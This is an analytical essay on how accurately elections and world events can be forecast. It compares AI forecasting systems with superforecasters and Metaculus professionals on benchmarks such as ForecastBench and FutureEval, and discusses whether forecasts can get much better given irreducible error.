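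A 95% chance of a better record is a demanding standard, and a few elections can provide some evidence without meeting it. Each election also provides more evidence if forecasters predict the margin instead of just the winner. If one forecaster typically misses the margin by 4 points and another by 2, and their errors are independent, the better one needs about seven elections, or 28 years, to reach the 95% standard. If the better one typically misses by 3.5 points, it takes about 150 elections.

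Another reply is that each presidential election produces results in 50 states. These add less information than their number suggests, because a forecaster who is wrong in one state is often wrong in others. Suppose a forecaster predicts N states in each of T elections, every prediction has the same variance σ² in whether it is right, and ρ is the correlation between any two states in the same year. Grimmer and colleagues give the variance of the measured accuracy as

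σ²(1 − ρ) / (N × T) + σ²ρ / T

Adding states shrinks the first term but not the second. If ρ is 0.2, 50 states provide only as much information as 4.6 independent ones, and even thousands of counties with the same correlation would provide no more than five would.

Scoring forecasts state by state still reduces the number of elections needed to tell forecasters apart. Grimmer and colleagues treated a 2020 forecasting model as the truth, simulated thousands of years of elections from it, and compared a forecaster who knew that model with four less accurate forecasts. Using Brier scores for individual states, they needed 14 to 22 elections to distinguish the forecaster who knew the model from the others. Using the national electoral vote, they needed at least 29, and in one comparison more than 1,000. They warn that the forecaster who is best on the average state may not be best at predicting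 the national winner, because that outcome depends on a few close states.

Congressional elections offer hundreds of races every two years, but Grimmer and colleagues doubt that skill at predicting them carries over to presidential contests. Even congressional results are hard to interpret, as the 2026 midterms show. Democrats won both chambers, and *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election* (Morris, 2026) lists the final chances that leading forecasters gave them. FiftyPlusOne is Morris's own model, while Polymarket and Kalshi are prediction markets, where the prices of bets serve as probabilities.

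| Forecaster | Democrats win the House | Democrats win the Senate |
|---|---|---|
| FiftyPlusOne | 98% | 79% |
| Silver Bulletin | 96% | 82% |
| Polymarket | 94.5% | 76% |
| Kalshi | 94% | 75.5% |

On these two questions, the most confident forecaster gets the best score, and a forecast of 100% would have beaten them all. Scoring individual races gives a different ranking. McClure (2026), in *Polymarket vs FLIPR House predictions*, found that Polymarket did better than Silver Bulletin's model on the House races, but cautions that this was only one contest. According to a New York Times analysis quoted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026), markets were no better than forecasting models for most of the campaign but did better near the end, when polls and forecasts were out of date.

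Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports a Brier score of 0.086 for the company's own forecasters on 16 races, against 0.101 for Polymarket. Both scores assume that the Democrat would win the undecided race in Alaska. Four races (Iowa, Ohio, Michigan and South Carolina) account for nearly all the gap. In each of them, the superforecasters gave the Democrat a higher chance than Polymarket did, and the Democrat won. Since Democrats beat their polls almost everywhere, the four results are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

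### What AI added in 2026

Some researchers have tried to replace poll respondents with language models that answer as imaginary voters. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* describes a test on 14 Senate races. The researchers created 1,000 imaginary voters per state, matched to the 2024 results and to newer data on party loyalty, and used OpenAI's GPT-6 to estimate how each would vote. They finalized the forecasts five weeks before the election.

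| | Simulated voters | Polling averages on the same day |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a financial interest in this result, but it tested the method on elections that had not yet happened. The simulation was least accurate for young people, independents and people who had not voted in 2024. Pollsters have the most to gain from surveying these groups because their past behaviour is the least useful for predicting their views.

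In *Polling Without People*, Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026) gave simulated voters life stories, memories of major events and, in some cases, recent news. These voters favoured Democrats by 18.7 points in the national House vote, compared with 8.7 in the polling average. The result was roughly halfway between, so the simulation overestimated the Democratic margin by about as much as the polls underestimated it.

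A standard correction may not fix such simulations, because their errors differ from one simulation to another. Verasight's results erred toward Republicans, while those of Jonaitis and colleagues erred toward Democrats. Verasight's results also understated the differences between groups of voters, whereas Smith (2026) found in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate them. A language model may be good at combining existing evidence about voters, but it cannot find out what people have decided since that evidence was collected.

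AI may even lower the limit on forecast accuracy by making real polls worse. *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls* (Dimock, 2026) lists fake respondents and synthetic AI surveys among the reasons the midterms were hard to poll. If AI programs pose as voters in online polls, every forecaster who relies on those polls, human or AI, has less information.

AI systems can also forecast elections directly, from polls and other evidence. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported that AI systems were close to professional forecasters on general questions about world events by summer 2026. For *I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms*, Wheeler (2026) asked ten chatbots who would win each chamber. When they could read the polls and betting markets, all ten correctly predicted that Democrats would win both. Without the polls, six predicted that Republicans would keep the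 Senate.

Much of the chatbots' success thus came from the polls. Wheeler asked them for winners instead of probabilities, so their answers can't be scored against the markets or the statistical models. Their agreement is also weak evidence of skill, because they used largely the same sources.

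## How AI forecasters compare with the best people on world events

Forecasting tournaments can compare AI with people much sooner than presidential elections can, because they settle hundreds of questions a year, on topics such as wars, interest rates and car sales, rather than one every four years. Most of the evidence comes from two projects. Metaculus, a forecasting website, gives AI programs and professional forecasters the same questions at the same time. ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, compares current AI systems' forecasts with those that superforecasters made in 2024. By summer 2026, the best AI systems performed about as well as the people in both.

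### Professionals against bots on Metaculus

Metaculus runs a series of AI forecasting tournaments called FutureEval. Anyone can enter a bot, a program that searches for news about each question, passes the news to one or more language models and submits a forecast. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes the spring 2026 season, in which 173 bots competed on 297 questions. The questions included how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing before 15 March.

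Ten professional forecasters, or Pros, answered 99 of the same questions. Metaculus picks Pros for their accuracy on its site and their clear explanations. They had three days for each question and could read and discuss each other's forecasts. Metaculus hid those forecasts from the bots, which had only the last 90 minutes of the three days to answer. Both bots and Pros could look up betting prices for the same events on other websites.

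Metaculus then compares the Pros with a team of ten bots. It picks the bots that did best on the questions the Pros did not answer, so a bot can't get onto the team through luck on the shared questions. For a yes-or-no question, each team's forecast is the median of its members' probabilities. The bot team's score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability)

where both probabilities are for what actually happened. A negative score means the Pros did better. If the Pros gave the actual outcome 80% and the bots gave it 79%, the score is −1.3. If the bots gave it only 65%, the score is −21.

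Wilson lists the bot team's average score for each of the six seasons that included Pros. The last column converts each score into the probability the bots would have given to an outcome that the Pros put at 80%.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval | Bots' equivalent of the Pros' 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 71% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 73% |
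| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 67% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 65% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 79% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.0 | 80% |

The Pros' lead was statistically significant in three of the first four seasons, but not in either season of 2026. No Pros took part between mid-2025 and early 2026, so the table doesn't show when the bots caught up.

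For summer 2026 the p-value was 0.935. If the two teams were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 93.5% of the time. That doesn't show that the teams are equally accurate. The gap was smaller in summer than in spring, but the estimate was also less precise, since the summer interval in the table, which is implied by the p-value, is wider.

In spring, the Pros beat the bots on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Under this scoring rule, a few questions can strongly affect the average. If something happens that the Pros put at 20% and the bots at 5%, the bots score −139. Over 99 questions, that one score lowers their average by 1.4 points, which is more than the gap between the Pros and the bots in spring.

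Bots compare worse with Pros individually than as teams. When Metaculus ranked bots and Pros together, Pros took nine of the top ten places in spring and six in summer, including the top four. In spring, the best single bot scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Bots seem to gain more than Pros from being combined. The Pros had already read each other's forecasts, so their mistakes were probably more alike, and a median would then remove less of the error. Adding weak bots doesn't help, though. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 in summer.

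Part of the improvement comes from the software around the language models. Metaculus enters its own simple bots, which all use the same short prompt with different models. At least one had finished in the top ten in every earlier tournament, but in spring 2026 the best came 18th. Metaculus' *FutureEval* estimates that adding good software to a strong model improves its forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. The winning bots also used more research sources than the others.

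### The first AI win in the Metaculus Cup

Metaculus also runs a seasonal contest, the Metaculus Cup, in which people and AI systems compete as individuals on about fifty questions. In spring 2026, people came first and second and an AI from the company Preseen came third, according to Astral Codex Ten. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that an AI won for the first time that summer.

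*Tetlock Among the Machines* (De Neufville, 2026) gives the standings on 20 August, shortly before the Cup ended. A bot called laertes was first with 661 points, a human was second with 621, and AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with Preseen, but had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. He now thinks the models are close to the best people, partly because they can do a week's research in half an hour. For one Cup question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

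Even so, de Neufville compares the Cup to an exhibition match, and luck plays a large part in a contest of fifty questions. A second AI win would be more informative, but the next Cup runs until 1 January 2027 (Metaculus, 2026).

### ForecastBench and the superforecasters

Each round of ForecastBench has 500 questions, all yes-or-no. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from sources such as economic statistics, share prices and records of armed conflict. The other half are market questions, taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites, including Polymarket and Metaculus.

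The benchmark adjusts Brier scores for the difficulty of the questions and converts them to an index:

index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

A perfect forecaster scores 100, and someone who always says 50% scores 50. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) reports overall scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best specialized AI systems, 62.8 for the public and just over 61 for ordinary language models. Someone who gave a 68.9% chance to each event on a list would score 68.9 if all of them happened. Harford points out that this is much better than guessing but still far from perfect.

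The main announcement was the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and uses a model to combine forecasts from several others. Its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' (p = 0.41). Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were a little further behind, but the institute could not clearly separate them from the superforecasters either (p-values of about 0.15).

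AI caught up with the superforecasters first on dataset questions, matching them in May. By July 17, AI entries ranked above them on a preliminary leaderboard that uses only dataset questions. These questions suit AI because answering them well depends on looking up a lot of data and working out how often something has happened before. The institute considers market questions a better test of human-like judgment because many concern one-off events. In late June, Cassi's system became the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

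The institute cautioned that the margins of error overlap so much that the results fit parity better than an AI lead. It also said that scores could shift as more questions resolve and that, because the superforecasters last took part in 2024, the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable over time.

### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts, replied in *Not So Fast* that the AI systems had been compared with people who stopped forecasting two years earlier. The superforecasters answered their questions once, in July 2024. They worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although research has found that they do better in teams. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, an average of about eight people answered each question, whereas the company uses 16 or more even for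 a basic client job.

Good Judgment also objects to the questions. Some market questions are much like dataset questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Developers now know where the dataset questions come from and can train their systems for them, while the superforecasters saw them without warning. The company says its clients ask about messier problems with little data, and usually want more than a yes-or-no probability.

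These complaints are reasonable, though the company making them has an obvious interest in the answer. ForecastBench may understate what superforecasters can do, but the complaints don't establish by how much. On market questions, it seems to matter little that people and AI answered different questions. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, adjusted the superforecasters' score for the difficulty of their questions, and it barely changed.

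A bigger problem is that only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions have resolved. ForecastBench scores these questions by subtracting the Brier score of the market price from the forecaster's own. By August 2026, the superforecasters had beaten the price by 0.0173 and Cassi had beaten it by 0.0220. Cassi did better by 0.0047, but within the margin of error, the superforecasters' lead over the price could be as small as 0.0016 or as large as 0.0354.

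Comparing published scores from different dates can also mislead. In April, Good Judgment could cite a wide human lead on market questions, 80.3 to 75.8. By August, the superforecasters were behind, 75.6 to 76.6. Their forecasts had not changed, but the newly resolved questions were harder on average, which lowers everyone's score on the index. The AI score rose by less than a point even though the best system had improved a good deal relative to the market.

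The Metaculus comparison avoids several of Good Judgment's objections, because the Pros answered the same questions as the bots in the same week and could discuss them. In July, Good Judgment cited the Pros' large lead as evidence that people were still ahead, but the spring results, which Metaculus published in September, showed that the lead had almost disappeared. However, Metaculus's questions still resolve within months, and its Pros are not Good Judgment's superforecasters working in their usual way.

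The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new superforecaster round for fall 2026, and Harford reports that the institute is gathering more human forecasts. No results had appeared by early December. A new round would replace the 2024 baseline, but if the superforecasters again work alone, Good Judgment's objection about teams will still apply.

Both contests provide little evidence about conditional questions, such as how a change in policy would affect crime. About a year before *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) was published, the institute tested AI on such questions and found it significantly worse at them than at ordinary ones. Alexander writes that AI now equals or beats top people on ordinary questions, but the experts Alexander consulted thought it was still behind top superforecasters on conditional ones.

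### Whether AI systems copy the market

For each market question, ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. A system could therefore get a respectable score by repeating that price. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 nearly did this, giving forecasts that had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. If the leading systems do the same, their scores mostly measure the skill of the people who trade in those markets.

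Dominus tested this by calculating the score a forecaster would get from copying the market price. The table gives scores on market questions in August 2026.

| Forecaster | Index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who submits the price shown | 70.9 |
| Anyone who submits the price on the day forecasts are due | 72.3 |
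| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

Without the market price, the baseline models did little better than answering 50% every time. With it, they improved greatly, but copying the price exactly would have worked better. Most other entries also did worse than the market. Of the 527 that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse. However, the baseline models lack the search tools that many competitors use, so their poor results without the price don't show that the best systems depend on it as heavily.

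Cassi's score is hard to explain by copying alone, because it is 5.7 points above the score for repeating the price shown and 4.3 points above the score for looking up the latest price. The superforecasters saw the prices too, and some mentioned them in their written explanations. One judged a price of 36% to be about right. Disqualifying the AI systems for using the price would therefore mean disqualifying the superforecasters too.

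It isn't certain that either Cassi or the superforecasters beat the market. Testing 527 entries will produce a few apparent winners by luck, and Dominus found none after a standard correction for this. Dominus still accepts the uncorrected results for Cassi (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017), because other people had singled them out weeks earlier. That is fair for the superforecasters, who were the human benchmark from the start, but less convincing for Cassi, because the institute had singled it out for scoring well on what were probably many of the same questions.

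Other highly ranked entries stay closer to the market. One gave a forecast within half a percentage point of the market price on 67% of questions. But about half of market questions have a price below 5% or above 95%, where a forecaster who never looked at the market might well give almost the same number. Dominus therefore treats the similarity as a sign of possible copying rather than proof of it.

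Good Judgment cites a Financial Times test in which an AI system forecast the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. The AI only matched the market and, according to its own explanations, had relied heavily on market prices. Before the September 2025 meeting, at which the Fed cut rates, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was for a time below 90%.

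One correct call is weak evidence that the superforecasters judged the odds better. Saying 100% instead of 90% improves the Brier score by 0.01 if the event happens and worsens it by 0.19 if it doesn't. Saying 100% is therefore better on average only if the true chance is above 95%, and we can't tell from a single cut whether it was. Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions, which would be stronger evidence. They also couldn't have gained their lead over Polymarket on the 2026 Senate races just by copying prices, although that lead came mostly from four races.

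A system that only copies market prices can't be more accurate than the market. The Metaculus tournaments make copying harder because the organizers don't give the bots a price and the bots can't see the Pros' forecasts. The bots can still find prices for some events by searching.

### How many questions would settle it

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many questions. In spring 2026, 99 shared questions gave a margin of 3.62 points on either side of the bots' average. Narrowing this to 1 point would take

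99 × (3.62 / 1)² ≈ 1,300 questions

A 1-point lead is the difference between giving an outcome 80% and giving it about 79%. Even with 1,300 questions, a real lead of that size would be statistically significant only about half the time. Metaculus would need about 2,600 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

These figures assume that the questions are independent and that scores vary as much from question to question as they did in spring. Both assumptions are optimistic, because several questions may depend on the same war or the same company's results, and scores varied more in summer. If the summer season had about 100 shared questions, its results imply that detecting a 1-point margin would take roughly 4,000 questions.

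At 99 questions a season and three seasons a year, Metaculus would need more than four years to reach 1,300. By then the early results would be for bots that nobody used any more. To measure the bots of a particular year, the organizers would have to ask more questions each season, but the Pros have time to forecast only so many. A program can generate thousands of questions and AI can answer them all, but each one needs careful human forecasts before it can count towards the comparison.

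### A plateau or a pause

The bots' score improved by about 19 points between spring 2025 and spring 2026, then by only 1 point between spring and summer 2026. The 1-point change has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, so the true change may have been anywhere from a 6-point drop to an 8-point gain. It therefore doesn't show that progress stopped once the bots reached the level of the best people.

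AI forecasters had previously improved by about 2 points a month, and the two 2026 seasons were roughly four months apart, so a gain of 8 points would mean they hadn't slowed down. The results are consistent with a plateau, a pause or, just barely, continued progress at the old pace.

From mid-2024 to mid-2025, the bots showed no clear improvement over four seasons, and their true level could have been about −15 throughout. They rose above that level within a year, so a few flat seasons are weak evidence of a lasting limit.

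The score also measures only the gap between the teams. It would stay near zero if both had reached the accuracy ceiling, but it would also be near zero while the bots were overtaking the Pros. De Neufville says that top forecasters already use AI to find information and check their analysis. If the Pros do this too, better AI will make both teams more accurate, and the gap could stay small for years.

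## Whether forecasts of world events can get much better

If the best AI systems and the best people now score about the same on world events, one possible reason is that both are close to the limit of possible accuracy. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, because these events have a high irreducible error and people are already close to it. They were most confident that AI would not outperform teams of people, especially teams with simple automated tools.

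Even if the irreducible error is high, people may be far from it. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Metaculus Pros' Brier scores are about 0.13 better than the 0.25 that someone would get by answering 50% to every question, so the Pros score about 0.12. If every question had a true chance of 14% or 86%, a perfect forecaster would also score 0.12, and the Pros could not improve. But if every question had a true chance of 5% or 95%, a perfect forecaster would score 0.0475, and the Pros' forecasts would typically be off by 27 percentage points.

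### What "meaningfully" would have to mean

Testing the prediction requires deciding how big a lead counts as meaningful. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they don't know how much to allow for minor human limitations such as poor calibration. A simple formula can correct calibration without any new insight into world events, so an AI system that won only through better calibration would not have shown much.

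The tools the human team may use also matter. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI is not more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people acting with its help. But if the team can look up the best AI system's forecast and copy it, the AI can never win. The prediction is testable only if the team is limited to simpler tools, such as a program that averages the team's forecasts and corrects their calibration.

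*Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010) suggests that differences of a few percent in forecasting error rarely matter in politics, policy or business, because a forecast is only one part of a decision with many other sources of error. A 5% cut in the typical error lowers the Brier score by about 10%, or 0.012 for the Pros. A reasonable test would therefore be whether AI can beat a team of Pros by more than about 0.01 on questions the organizers choose in advance. To lose by that much, the team would have to miss the true probability by at least 10 percentage points on average.

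### Football, baseball and films

Goel and colleagues wanted to know how much better prediction markets are than simple formulas. For American football, they used 7,152 games from 1978 to 2008. Their formula started with the home team's usual 58% chance of winning and added half the difference between the two teams' recent winning records. If the home team had won 12 of its last 16 games and the visitors 8 of 16, the formula gave the home team

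0.58 + (0.75 − 0.50) / 2 = 70.5%

They used a similar formula for 19,633 baseball games. The formula for the opening-weekend revenue of 97 films used the number of screens and web searches for each film. The table also includes a crude forecast that treats every game or film the same.

| Typical error | Crude forecast | Simple formula | Market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football, final margin in points | 14.5 | 13.7 | 13.3 |
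| Baseball, home team's chance of winning | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Films, natural logarithm of revenue | 1.90 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

The market's error was only 3% lower than the formula's for football and 6% lower for films. The formula's forecast of a film's revenue was typically off by a factor of 2.0, and the market's by a factor of 1.9.

The football market looks better when we compare how much of the variation each method explains. Compared with the crude forecast, the formula removes 11% of the average squared error and the market removes 16%. The market therefore explains about one and a half times as much variation as the formula, even though its typical error is almost the same. For films the figures are 87% and 88%, so the market added very little.

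Two forecasting methods with similar scores may both be far from the ceiling, but this is less likely when one of them is a large betting market than when both are formulas. Gamblers in Nevada bet more than $1.1 billion on football in 2008, and anyone with much better forecasts could have won some of that money. Goel and colleagues also tried to improve the market's forecasts by adjusting for which teams were playing, and failed. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, had an AI coding tool repeat the study on recent sports bets. The tool reported almost the same results, even though the markets are now far larger. Alexander couldn't follow its reasoning, however, and doesn't vouch for the results.

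Sports leagues try to keep games close, which could explain why the market did little better than the formula. To check, Goel and colleagues looked only at football games between a team with a winning record and one with a losing record. The gap was still small: the formula's error was 13.5 points, against 13.0 and 13.2 for two betting markets. The market also did little better than the formula at predicting film revenue, which studios don't try to make hard to predict. In a blog post also called *Prediction Without Markets*, Goel (2010) concedes that in other fields markets may have a larger advantage, or a small advantage may matter more.

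### Whether world events are like sport

Daniel Reeves, who worked on the 2010 study, thinks its lesson applies widely. In AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, Reeves argues that most things people want to predict are about as hard as next month's weather, so AI will become only slightly better than the best human forecasters. Reeves considers forecasting an exception among skills in this respect.

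In a footnote, Reeves concedes that the argument may not hold for a true superintelligence and says it is about the next couple of years. The argument is therefore more a prediction about near-term AI than a claim about the ceiling on forecasting accuracy, which would apply equally to a superintelligence with the same information.

Alexander replies that sport is unusually hard to predict. Football markets beat a constant forecast of 50% by only about 0.04 Brier points, while the Pros beat it by 0.13 on Metaculus, where most questions are about geopolitics. Even the most one-sided game might be 90–10, but forecasters can be much more than 90% confident that the United States won't bomb Canada next month.

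Comparing 0.04 with 0.13 can mislead, because 50% is a much worse guess for world events than for football. A forecaster who always gives the home team its usual 58% scores 0.244, hardly better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. Most of the dramatic events that forecasters ask about don't happen. In the intelligence agency's tournament that Satopää and colleagues studied, only about 20% of questions ended in a change from the status quo. Someone who answered 20% every time would score 0.16, which is 0.09 better than always saying 50%, without knowing anything about the individual questions. Part of the Pros' 0.13 may also come from knowing that such events are usually unlikely.

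Easy questions also improve a forecaster's score while leaving almost no room for anyone to do better. If the true chance that the United States bombs Canada is 0.1% and a Pro says 1%, the mistake adds less than 0.0001 to the Pro's Brier score on average. Alexander's figures are good evidence that world events are more predictable than football, but not that AI can predict them much better than the Pros.

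Alexander also suggests that some questions have almost no irreducible error. For example, someone who fully understood AI and economics might be able to predict whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050. That seems too optimistic, because the answer also depends on wars, laws and elections over the next 24 years. Nobody can check such a prediction until 2050.

### Three guesses at the limit

To estimate how good AI forecasters could become, Alexander uses a scale on which a constant forecast of 50% scores −20, an average person 0, the Pros about 35 and a perfect forecaster 100. Samotsvety, a team of especially successful forecasters, scores between 40 and 50. The scale itself doesn't show how much room is left, because irreducible error makes a score of 100 impossible. Alexander therefore tries three analogies, which he calls anchors:

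- AI reaches **56** if it beats the best people by as much as Goel's markets beat simple formulas.
- It reaches **65** if it beats Samotsvety by as much as Samotsvety beats ordinary professionals.
- It reaches **85** if the best forecasters are as far from the limit as the best chess players are. Alexander puts chess champions about three pawns below perfect play, or three times the gap between the world champion and an average grandmaster. He then treats Samotsvety as the champion and the Pros as the grandmasters.

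Alexander next imagines a prediction market that gives a 50% chance to an event that later happens. On average, an AI at these three levels would give the event a 54%, 56% or 62% chance.

These look like small improvements, but the AI doesn't know in advance which events will happen, so it would have to move further from 50% than the averages suggest. Suppose it says 64% on half the questions and 36% on the other half, and is calibrated. Of the events that happen, 64% will be ones it put at 64%, and the rest will be ones it put at 36%. Its average forecast for the events that happen is then

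0.64 × 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.36 ≈ 54%

The table does the same for each anchor. The last column is the number of independent questions, each with a market price of 50%, needed for an 80% chance of a statistically significant lead over the market.

| Anchor | Average forecast when the event happens | Forecasts that would produce it | Brier score (market: 0.25) | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | 54% | 36% or 64% | 0.23 | 370 |
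| 65 | 56% | 33% or 67% | 0.22 | 240 |
| 85 | 62% | 26% or 74% | 0.19 | 100 |

Even the lowest anchor would be a meaningful improvement on these questions, because it is twice the 0.01 threshold and a move from 50% to 64% could easily change a decision. In an earlier Astral Codex Ten post, Alexander expected the contest between AI and people to give a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two. That timeline is plausible if AI gains this much, but a lead of 0.01 would take about 750 such questions to detect, and most tournament questions are not close to 50%.

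The anchors are very rough. Samotsvety's score of 50 comes from the team's own account of its record, which Alexander calls something of an advertisement, and a reviewer suggested 40 instead. A score of 50 puts Samotsvety 15 points ahead of the Pros, so the second anchor is 50 + 15 = 65. A score of 40 reduces the lead to 5 points and the anchor to 45. The chess anchor adds three times the lead to Samotsvety's score, so it falls even further, from 95 to 55. Alexander puts it at 85.

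Alexander also admits that the scale is logarithmic, so a 20-point gain means less progress near the top than near the bottom. He says he guessed some of the reference scores and relied increasingly on AI for the arithmetic.

More importantly, none of the anchors measures irreducible error. Chess has no chance or hidden information, so the three-pawn gap comes entirely from people's mistakes. We can't use it to estimate how much of next year's politics depends on things nobody can know today. Alexander doesn't claim to have found the limit, and gives about a 70% chance that AI will forecast far better than the best people.

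### What the best forecasters still get wrong

Another way to look for room for improvement is to study the mistakes that good forecasters make. In Satopää and colleagues' model, an event happens if the sum of all signals for and against it, past and future, is positive. A forecaster sees only some of these signals and may also react to irrelevant ones. Bias is a consistent tendency to guess too high or too low, information is how closely the forecaster's impression follows the true total, and noise is variation in that impression unrelated to the total.

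Satopää and colleagues attributed roughly 50% of ordinary forecasters' Brier score to noise, about 25% to bias and about 25% to missing information. How much a forecaster gains from removing noise depends on how much they know, so the researchers averaged over every order of fixing the three problems. In some of those orders, the forecaster becomes omniscient before removing the noise. That is impossible because some of the signals don't exist yet, so the shares partly reflect improvements nobody could make.

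A more realistic question is how much forecasters would improve if they removed all their bias and noise but learned nothing new. The table shows this improvement, calculated by putting Satopää and colleagues' estimates into their formula for the expected Brier score.

| | Untrained individuals | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Bias (0 is none) | 0.36 | −0.09 |
| Information (1 is omniscience) | 0.32 | 0.60 |
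| Noise (0 is none) | 1.02 | 0.28 |
| Brier score according to the formula | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Brier score without bias or noise | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Actual Brier score | 0.19 | 0.08 |

According to the formula, untrained people could cut their score by almost half without learning anything new, and superforecasters could cut theirs by a little under a quarter. These figures are rough because the formula gives both groups worse scores than they really had. The superforecasters actually scored 0.08, which is better than the 0.10 that the formula gives as the best possible score with their information. If a cut of a quarter is still about right, it would take them to about 0.06.

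The superforecasters' information score was 0.60, and the missing 0.40 includes both clues they overlooked and events that hadn't happened yet. The model can't separate the two, so the score doesn't measure how much of the knowable information they had. A better forecaster with access to the same sources could improve only by using the overlooked clues.

Some of the remaining error may come from the tournament itself. In roughly the last ten days before a question resolved, superforecasters became more biased than ordinary trained teams because they gave change too low a probability. Satopää and colleagues suspect that they were trying to finish first. Someone who believes an event has a 5% chance can forecast 0.5% instead and get a slightly better score whenever it doesn't happen. If 5% is correct, this worsens the average Brier score by only 0.002, but it would lower the average score by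 about 7 points under the logarithmic rule that Metaculus uses to compare Pros and bots.

### What averaging can and can't add

In Satopää and colleagues' study of methods for combining forecasts, averaging untrained individuals' forecasts, which needs no AI, improved Brier scores by about 0.05 at 30 days. Reducing noise improved scores by 0.07, but greater bias and lost information worsened them by 0.02.

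Averaging forecasts loses information when forecasters know different things. Suppose two people start at 50%, and each finds an independent clue that justifies 70%. Someone who knew both clues should say 84%, but the average of the two forecasts is still 70%. More complex methods, designed to recover the lost information, had some success with ordinary forecasters. Prediction markets were the best at combining scattered information.

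Simply averaging superforecasters' predictions did about as well as any other way of combining them, except shortly before a question resolved. Satopää and colleagues conclude that superforecasters mostly had the same information and disagreed because of noise. They suggest there may be little useful public information left for superforecasters to find.

This is some of the best evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view, but it has a large gap. If every superforecaster missed a report in a local newspaper, combining their forecasts could not recover the information, but an AI system that reads far more than people can might still find it. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* notes that the best forecasters spent more time deliberating and updated their forecasts more. This doesn't prove that the extra work made them more accurate, but if it did,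 AI could do much more of it at low cost.

An AI system that only removed noise would therefore have little advantage over a good team. To beat the team by a meaningful margin, it would probably have to find evidence the team missed or interpret the same evidence better.

### How accuracy falls with lead time

Forecasts of world events get less accurate the further ahead they look, but at very different rates. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored predictions people made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Forecasters estimated the chance that various countries would openly become nuclear powers. In 1997 they also forecast whether borders would change or regions would break away.

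| Average Brier score | Experts | Non-experts | Always stating the overall frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 | About 0.08 |
| Border changes and secessions | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.13 |

The error grew by about 0.002 a year for nuclear weapons and 0.005 a year for borders, or 2.5 times as fast. Some of this growth reflects how the questions were framed rather than a loss of skill. They asked whether something would happen at any point in the period, so more of the events happened over 25 years than over 5. If an event had a 5% chance and nothing more could be known about it, a perfect forecaster would have an average error of 0.0475. If the chance rose to 23% over a longer period, the same forecaster's average error would be 0.18.

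The experts' lead on nuclear weapons shows that at least 0.02 of the non-experts' error was avoidable. Expertise made no clear difference to forecasts about borders. Border changes may be close to unpredictable that far ahead, or the experts may have been studying the wrong things.

The evidence is thin, as Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and few of them were experts. The 25-year nuclear results depend on India, Pakistan and North Korea. The researchers also chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success, so long-range forecasts on other subjects may be less accurate.

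Some long-range errors are simply bad arithmetic. If an event has a 5% chance of happening in any five-year period, and the periods are independent, its chance over 25 years is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

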